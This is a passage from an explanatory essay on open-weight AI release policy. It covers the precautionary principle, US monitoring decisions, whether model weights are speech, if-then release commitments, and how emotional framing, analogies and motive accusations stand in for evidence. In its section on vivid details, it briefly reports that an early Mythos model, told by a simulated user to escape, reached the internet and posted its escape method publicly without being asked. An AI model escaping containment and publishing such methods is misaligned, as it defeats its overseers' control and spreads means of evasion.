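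The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because restrictions create risks too. A strict precautionary rule would stop a developer from publishing a model that might help terrorists, but it would also stop a government from restricting open models, since nobody can prove that the resulting concentration of power would be safe. The principle supports one side only if people ignore the risks of the other.

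In the example, if the possible harm is set at 100,000 instead of 1,000, waiting becomes better once p exceeds 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, so a critic who imagines a large enough disaster can justify delaying almost any release. A supporter can likewise justify almost any release by imagining a permanent tyranny built on closed AI.

The mild version survives this objection because it requires only that uncertainty not excuse inaction and that measures be worth their cost. The OECD describes quasi-option value as a more formal notion of precaution, and the idea applies to irreversible losses on either side. In the OECD's climate change example, waiting for better science may avoid spending that could not be recovered, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime. For open models, the comparison supports short delays that are likely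 to produce useful evidence much more strongly than bans with no end date.

### The US decision to monitor

The NTIA faced this question in 2024, after President Biden asked it to review open-weight models. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency recommended monitoring, with no restrictions "at this time". According to FedScoop, it found too little evidence to decide either that restrictions were warranted or that they "will never be appropriate in the future".

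NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommends that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, if necessary by restricting access to some models. It also suggests watching the best closed models for early warnings, because open models would probably reach similar abilities within months or years. Companies and other groups gave the agency very different estimates of that delay. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the delay had fallen from about 28 months for GPT-2 to about eight for GPT-3.5. The Center for AI Policy estimated around a year and a half, and Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

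Monitoring left developers free to publish while the government gathered evidence, so critics of release still carried the burden of proof. The agency said it was preserving the option to restrict release, but this was true only for future models. Monitoring was a reasonable choice if no existing model was very dangerous and the warnings would come early enough.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The government has since used CAISI to do some of the testing that the NTIA wanted, but it is unclear what result would lead it to act. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models by mid-October, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered. The White House scheme leaves open models alone after release, but an essay in Tech Policy Press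 argues that whatever justifies government review of closed models also justifies it for open ones.

Monitoring can come too late, as it did with GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking ability 20 days after Zhipu released the weights. Defenders could use the results to prepare, but no government could use them to stop the release. Stopping a release requires evidence beforehand and somebody with authority over the developer.

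### Free speech and licensing

In the United States, courts may partly decide who carries the burden of proof. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so the government might have to meet a high standard to justify a law against publishing weights. The amendment does not limit private developers, who can withhold their own models without proving anything.

Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that they are, at least for language models. People choose a model's training text much as an editor chooses the contents of an anthology, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would represent the world differently from one trained on MSNBC. On this view, weights can be speech even though nobody can read them directly, just as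 a recording can be speech even though nobody can read the grooves of a disc.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answers that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights are mainly instructions for machines. The comparison with a disc also has a weakness, which Paradis partly acknowledges. A disc reproduces a particular recording, but a language model can produce endless contradictory statements.

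In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour restricting dangerous models and think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. They still examine what the government would have to show if the amendment did.

| How a court might treat the restriction | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| An outright ban on publishing certain speech | Publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
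| A rule aimed at the content of speech | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| A rule that does not depend on content | The rule is substantially related to an important interest |

An outright ban must meet a far stricter standard than the one in the break-even example. There, a 5% chance of disaster makes waiting the better choice, but it doesn't show that disaster will "surely" follow. A delay could therefore be wise policy and still fail in court. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to face an easier test. They note that the Supreme Court has upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that those groups were about to attack the United States.

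If weights are speech, a licensing system would generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems right, because an official with vague powers could block a model for political reasons or favour a large company over its competitors. The current framework is unpublished, so it could hardly provide clear standards if the government turned it into a licensing system for open models.

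These safeguards still allow the government to require a test. It could make a developer submit its model and wait for a fixed period, after which the government would have to justify keeping the weights private. But the tests need to be quick, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, since agencies probably lack the authority to create such a system.

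A court order against publication may not last if others can publish the same thing. In 1979, a US judge barred The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order barring an American developer from releasing model weights would be just as vulnerable if a foreign laboratory were about to release an equally capable model.

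### Deciding in advance

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Scott Alexander would wait for a first serious harm, but that may be too late if a release can't be undone.

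If-then commitments offer a partial answer. A developer or government says in advance what it will do if a test gives a particular result, so people can argue about the standard before they know which side the result will favour. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary. A commitment for an open model might read as follows, with invented terms.

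> We will hold back the weights for up to 90 days while two outside teams fine-tune the model for hacking. If either team makes it clearly better at breaking into test networks than the best existing open model, we will withhold the weights and review that decision every six months. Otherwise we will publish the weights by day 90. If another developer publishes an equally capable model first, we will decide within two weeks whether withholding ours still does any good.

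The threshold makes it harder to explain away a bad result, and the deadline stops a cautious reviewer from always asking for one more test. In the break-even example, if p starts at 5%, passing the test lowers it to about 1%. A second test that caught 80% of dangerous models and again meant losing 20 in benefits would be worth waiting for only if p were above about 2.7%, so the developer should publish. If p started at 20%, it would still be nearly 5% after a pass, and a second test would be worthwhile, provided it could catch dangers the first had missed.

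Review dates matter because a threshold can become outdated, for example if defences improve or a rival publishes a similar model. A government restriction could expire after a year unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The burden of proof would then start with the developer, who would have to test the model before publishing it, and shift once the model had passed to anyone who wanted a longer delay.

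A company can still rewrite its own commitment when the test results are inconvenient. If it publishes the terms beforehand, others can at least see the change, and a contract with the outside testers could let them publish their results whatever the company decides. Neither measure binds competitors, so a voluntary commitment works best for a developer far enough ahead for its own delay to matter.

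## Emotional framing and evidential support

Setting a threshold in advance requires an estimate of how likely a harm is, but in public debate strong words often replace that estimate. Framing is the choice of words, examples and comparisons that changes how a claim feels. Evidence for a claim is an observation that makes it more likely to be true, because the observation would be less expected if the claim were false. If "Criminals could empty your grandmother's bank account" and "the model could increase fraud losses" rest on the same test, someone who finds the first more convincing is responding to its framing.

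A well-informed person's alarm can still be weak evidence. If a security researcher who stayed calm about the last five models is frightened by the sixth, something has probably changed, but the alarm is much stronger evidence once the researcher explains the reasons for it. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, who works at Anthropic, said he had found more software bugs in a couple of weeks with Claude Mythos Preview than in the rest of his life. Outsiders can check part of this claim by counting the bugs he reports and the fixes that follow.

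### Why vivid claims seem more likely

Adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more probable, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In one experiment, professional forecasters estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations, although this could happen only if relations were suspended. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

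*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about the experiment, answers the objection that people took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". Each group saw only one forecast, so nobody could have read it that way. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a broader objection, that much of the error comes from asking for the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky's own 1983 results partly support him. On a question about heart attacks, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25% when they had to say how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Readers of a misuse scenario can similarly ask how many of 100 criminal groups with the model would succeed within a year.

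Details of a real event do not make it less probable, but many have no bearing on the danger. Wiblin tells how a researcher at Anthropic was eating a sandwich in a park when he got an email from an early version of Mythos, which was not supposed to have internet access. The sandwich makes the story memorable, but the far more important facts are that a simulated user had told the model to try to escape, and that the model then posted its method on public websites without being asked.

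People can also judge risks and benefits by feeling instead of estimating them, which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call the affect heuristic. In an experiment they published in 2000, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks as lower, although the text gave no information about the risks. A larger replication in 2022 supported the finding. The July 2026 letter that Microsoft published may have a similar effect when it describes AI spreading through "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". A reader who likes this picture may think open weights are safer without having learned anything about their safety. An alarming story about hackers can also make the benefits seem smaller.

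Dread can make people almost ignore probability, an effect Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. He cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who asked students how much they would pay to avoid a risk.

| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Making the risk of a shock 99 times as large raised the price by less than half. The students were answering hypothetical questions about small sums, so the result is only tentative evidence about voters and pandemics. Still, it suggests that someone who has vividly imagined an attack may react almost the same way to a chance of one in ten as to a chance of one in ten thousand.

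### What the April warnings said

In October 2026, Lambert collected statements made in April to show that prominent people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. One came from Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, and another from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model. Lambert offered a third statement, from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, as more reasonable.

| Speaker | Words that Lambert quotes | What the original adds |
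|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | "an actual disaster", if criminals or hostile states got the model | Examples of the model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | The fallout "could be severe" | A later passage giving "reason for optimism" |
| Mowshowitz | "It would be chaos" | The condition "If given to anyone with a credit card" |

Lambert's use of the quotation is fair. Wiblin did not mention open weights in that sentence, but was talking about the model falling into the wrong hands, and publishing the weights would have put it in those hands. However, Wiblin recorded the podcast on 9 April, when software makers had repaired only about 1% of the flaws that Anthropic had found. By the time Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, defenders had had months to make repairs, so a quiet September does not show that Wiblin was wrong about the danger in April.

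Lambert could have found stronger language in the same transcript. Wiblin says the model can break into "almost any computer on Earth" and describes a revolution in cybersecurity as "an apocalypse, some might say", without naming anyone who says it. He also makes one of Anthropic's examples sound worse. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system used for firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Wiblin says the flaw would let the model crash "all kinds of essential infrastructure", but omits the condition that the infrastructure must run OpenBSD.

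Anthropic's sentence is much more cautious. The company predicts that such abilities will spread, "potentially" beyond people committed to using them safely, and warns that the consequences "could" be severe. The two hedges make the warning almost impossible to refute, so readers learn little from it. The prediction that such abilities would soon spread was firmer, and it came true when GLM-5.3's weights appeared 143 days later.

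Mowshowitz was describing a product that anyone could buy. Lambert's shortened quotation omits this, so readers of an article about open models could easily think that Mowshowitz meant published weights. Still, if selling access would cause chaos, publishing the weights probably would too, since a seller can at least ban an account. The quotation also leaves out Mowshowitz's useful warning that he was taking Anthropic's word about what the model could do.

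Lambert thinks "chaos" is reasonable and "disaster" exaggerated, but it is hard to say why, since neither writer gave a number of victims or a sum of money. His own summary is stronger than anything he quotes. He wrote that people had presented Mythos as "a new class of cyber weapon" that could cause "mass societal destabilization", but neither phrase appears in the three quotations or in Anthropic's announcement. He was describing his impression of the warnings, which may be accurate, but a reader could mistake his summary for a quotation.

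### Loaded words on both sides

Dario Amodei's July statement for Anthropic uses the phrase "nightmare scenarios" for both his fear of authoritarian governments and his fear of misuse, but he says that publishing the weights is "irrelevant" to the first. A reader who remembers only that a statement about open weights discussed nightmares may associate the fear of a permanent dictatorship with a decision that, by his account, has no bearing on it.

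"Fearmongering" implies that people are both exaggerating and spreading fear on purpose. Lambert used the word in the title of his April essay for Interconnects, but offered evidence only of exaggeration, such as the earlier scares over GPT-2 and GPT-4 that came to nothing. The essay is more balanced than its title. Lambert considers the threat to computer security "far more tangible" than those earlier fears, and admits that it might make releasing some models "morally grey". He also says that he does not know how much special expertise went into Mythos or how bad the state of cybersecurity is. In October, he had argued that the impression a message leaves matters whatever its wording. His title was unfair by that standard too, because many readers would have taken it to mean that the people giving the warnings were dishonest.

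Scott Alexander heavily hedges his phrase "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs" in Astral Codex Ten. He says that if AI becomes the linchpin of the future, open weights feel like something that "could" make this difference, and later adds that there are ways to avoid serfdom without them, though they are "fewer and harder". Quoting only the phrase makes a neutral writer's tentative thought sound like a slogan for open release.

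Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, said in a June thread quoted by Willison (2026) that people should open up AI that improves itself and "democratize it as much as possible". The word "democratize" suggests that people get a vote. Publishing weights lets many more people use and change a model, but the developer alone decides whether to publish them, and even the people who might be harmed have no vote. The word therefore combines a well-supported claim about access with a claim about collective control that needs separate evidence. The signatories of the July letter avoid it and call open models "more accessible, adaptable, and widely available", which is easier to check.

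### Removing the loaded words

A simple way to separate framing from evidence is to remove the loaded words, write out the claim in full, and ask what evidence is left. In Wiblin's sentence, the loaded words are "actual disaster". Written out, the claim might be:

> If criminals or hostile governments had obtained Mythos Preview in April 2026, they would have done far more damage than they could with their existing tools.

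Wiblin offers good evidence that Mythos was better at hacking than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.6 turned bugs it had found in Firefox into effective attacks 1% of the time, and Mythos did so 72% of the time. The low share of repaired flaws is evidence that attackers would have found plenty of targets. He doesn't estimate how many criminals would have used the model, how quickly defenders would have responded, or how much damage he would call a disaster. Anthropic guesses that cybercrime already costs the world around $500 billion a year. A 10% increase would add $50 billion, and readers would disagree about whether that is a disaster.

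The sentence from the other side comes from Ben Brooks's article for AI Frontiers, which warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls by "invoking speculative risks" could create "a new form of digital feudalism". Here the loaded words are "speculative", "paywalls" and "feudalism". Without them, the claim might be:

> If developers offer their most capable models only as services, people who depend on those services will be unable to inspect, adapt or control them, and will find it very hard to leave.

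The first part of the claim needs little evidence, because it mostly follows from what a closed model is. The second part, that customers cannot leave, needs the most support, because customers can usually change suppliers. It also gives the word "feudalism" most of its force, since serfs were bound to the land. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that customers can suddenly lose a service, but not that they had nowhere else to go. Brooks would need figures on what it costs to switch and on how many businesses could manage with an open model that is some months behind.

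Both sentences keep some of their support without their loaded words. Those words hid that Wiblin hadn't specified the amount of damage and Brooks hadn't specified the difficulty of leaving.

The method also works on reports of experiments. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". By the lowest of their figures, the safeguards still stopped about a third of attempts to bypass them. That is poor protection, but readers can use the number to decide for themselves whether it is "meaningful".

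### Comparisons with weapons and the printing press

An analogy points out any real similarity between two things, but it also transfers people's feelings about one to the other. Readers can test it by naming the shared feature that supports the conclusion, then checking that feature directly.

In his April essay, Lambert argued that the cost of running tools like Mythos would keep them from "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He guessed that a model like Mythos would need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and warned readers not to treat his figures as established. GLM-5.3 can run in 217 gigabytes of memory, which three of those chips provide for about $300 a day at Lambert's price. A version that small may be slower or less capable, but cost now protects the public much less than he expected. The comparison with a nuclear bomb still exaggerates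 the danger, because defenders can repair the flaw that an exploit uses but can't do anything similar about a bomb that has gone off.

Artzi compares safeguards to locking a pistol in a cabinet rather than leaving it on the table. The analogy illustrates well how an imperfect barrier can still keep some people out. But nobody can copy a pistol for free, and locking one up achieves little if someone next door is giving away identical ones. The analogy therefore works best for a model that is clearly better than any people can already download.

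Some supporters of release adapt a slogan from the American gun debate, which Alexander reports as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This is plausible for weights that people have already downloaded, since criminals will keep their copies. But if nobody has published a model's weights, outlaws will not have the model either unless they steal it or someone else builds an equivalent.

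In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng compares AI models to hammers, arguing that there is only so much anyone can do to make a hammer safe and that the harm depends more on how people use it. Like a hammer, a general-purpose model has far more honest uses than criminal ones. But a hammer cannot plan a burglary or carry it out alone, and manufacturers do fit guards to more dangerous tools, such as circular saws. Ng also wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests, so his position is more moderate than the comparison suggests.

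People who favour release also compare open weights with the printing press, which spread knowledge despite rulers and churches that wanted to control it. Both allow cheap copying that a central authority cannot easily stop, and this similarity supports the claims about access and education. However, a press only reproduces what somebody has already written, whereas a capable model can write a new exploit and use it. The comparison also assumes that release will turn out well, because people already know that the press did. A comparison with leaded petrol could just as easily suggest the opposite. A history of many technologies, including those that turned out badly, would be better evidence than either comparison.

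### When emotion is legitimate

Emotion can help people understand how bad a harm would be. A description of an intensive care ward during a pandemic conveys severity that readers may badly underestimate from a death toll alone. An account of a business closing because another company withdrew the model it relied on can likewise convey the severity of losing freedom. Neither is evidence of how likely the harm is. The description of the ward would be the same whether the chance of a pandemic were 1% or 0.001%.

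Calm or jokey language can hide how severe a harm is. Alexander writes that if criminals use open models to hack people, "RIP them, but hundreds of people get hacked every day". He expects billions of dollars of damage and lawsuits against technology companies "with silly names". A hospital patient whose treatment stops during an attack loses just as much, however lightly the attack is described. Alexander admits that accepting such harms sounds callous. His argument for waiting may still be right, because it depends on how governments would react, but the jokes should not make the losses seem smaller than he expects.

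"Nightmare" may be an accurate word for an engineered pandemic. A writer who uses it should give the probability separately, as a number or at least a range, and say where the estimate comes from. The same goes for a writer who describes life under a permanent AI monopoly. Someone who has no estimate can say so, and argue that the harm is bad enough to justify finding out how likely it is.

### Accusations of commercial motive

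Much of the angriest language in this debate is about money. Artzi sees self-interest on every side. He suggests that Nvidia benefits when no company that trains or runs models is strong enough to develop its own chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share the July letter. Artzi also reports that Hugging Face, whose business is a model-sharing platform, asked OpenAI for a $100 million settlement after the July break-in, which looked to him like a gift to that platform. He finds some of the cynicism "too naked to bear", but he still calls the security reasons for closed models "not invalid" and lists arguments for open models that he considers important.

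Readers can use a source's interests to decide which claims to check first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in warning customers about a rival's free model, so Fasano and colleagues' findings on GLM-5.3 deserved checking. They pointed readers to the US government's assessment, and testers in Washington and Tokyo confirmed that the model had become much better at writing exploits. Nobody outside Anthropic has published the same comparison between GLM-5.3's safeguards and Claude's, so a careful reader should have less confidence in that comparison.

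Some writers treat a company's interest in a claim as proof that the claim is false. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* dismisses the threat as "ALL marketing" and Project Glasswing as "regulatory capture dressed up poorly as restraint". It also fairly questions whether Anthropic's 244-page report supports the headline claim of thousands of serious flaws. Much of the evidence needed to answer that question has since arrived. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but Mozilla's burst of Firefox repairs and the US government's exploit tests are hard to reconcile with flyingpenguin's description of the model's advance as "little more than a rounding error".

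Ng makes the wider accusation that "a meaningful fraction" of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear to capture regulators. The Hugging Face investigation he describes is evidence about the usefulness of open models, not about why safety researchers do their work. Lawfare repeats a more specific allegation from Axios, whose source near the Trump administration said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. Lobbying records and officials' testimony could show who is right about the lobbying, but not whether the models are dangerous, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

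Theories about motive are often too flexible to test. The Next Web wrote that the three closed-model companies missing from the July letter had the most to gain from a crackdown, but two of them signed within days. A wish for good publicity could explain this, as Artzi says it does for some signatories. But if self-interest explains both signing and refusing to sign, a company's signature is very little evidence of its motives.

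A company's sacrifices are better evidence that it believes its own warnings. Wiblin argues that Anthropic's warning was probably not advertising, because the company gave up billions of dollars in revenue by not selling Mythos to the public. The sacrifice may be smaller than he thinks, since selected partners could pay for access and the attention may have helped other sales. Even a large sacrifice would show only that Anthropic believed its warning, which could still be mistaken about the risk.

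Past conduct is also a better reason to distrust a source than its interest in the outcome alone. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation for its Fable model revealed safeguards that could limit the model's help without the user's knowledge. Researchers accused the company of misleading its customers and trying to hamper open-source research, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards against distillation visible. Customers now have a specific reason to check what the company says about how its services behave. The episode has much less bearing on whether GLM-5.3 can write exploits, which others have tested.

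Arguments for open release need the same checks. In a statement to the US Senate, Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that heavy regulation could let a few large companies dictate the future of AI. He also claimed that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their answers. His firm, which later signed the July letter, invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest in both claims. The claim about explaining models is false, because researchers still cannot reliably explain a large model's answers even when they have its weights. His warning about regulation is plausible, but whether it comes true depends on how governments write the rules.
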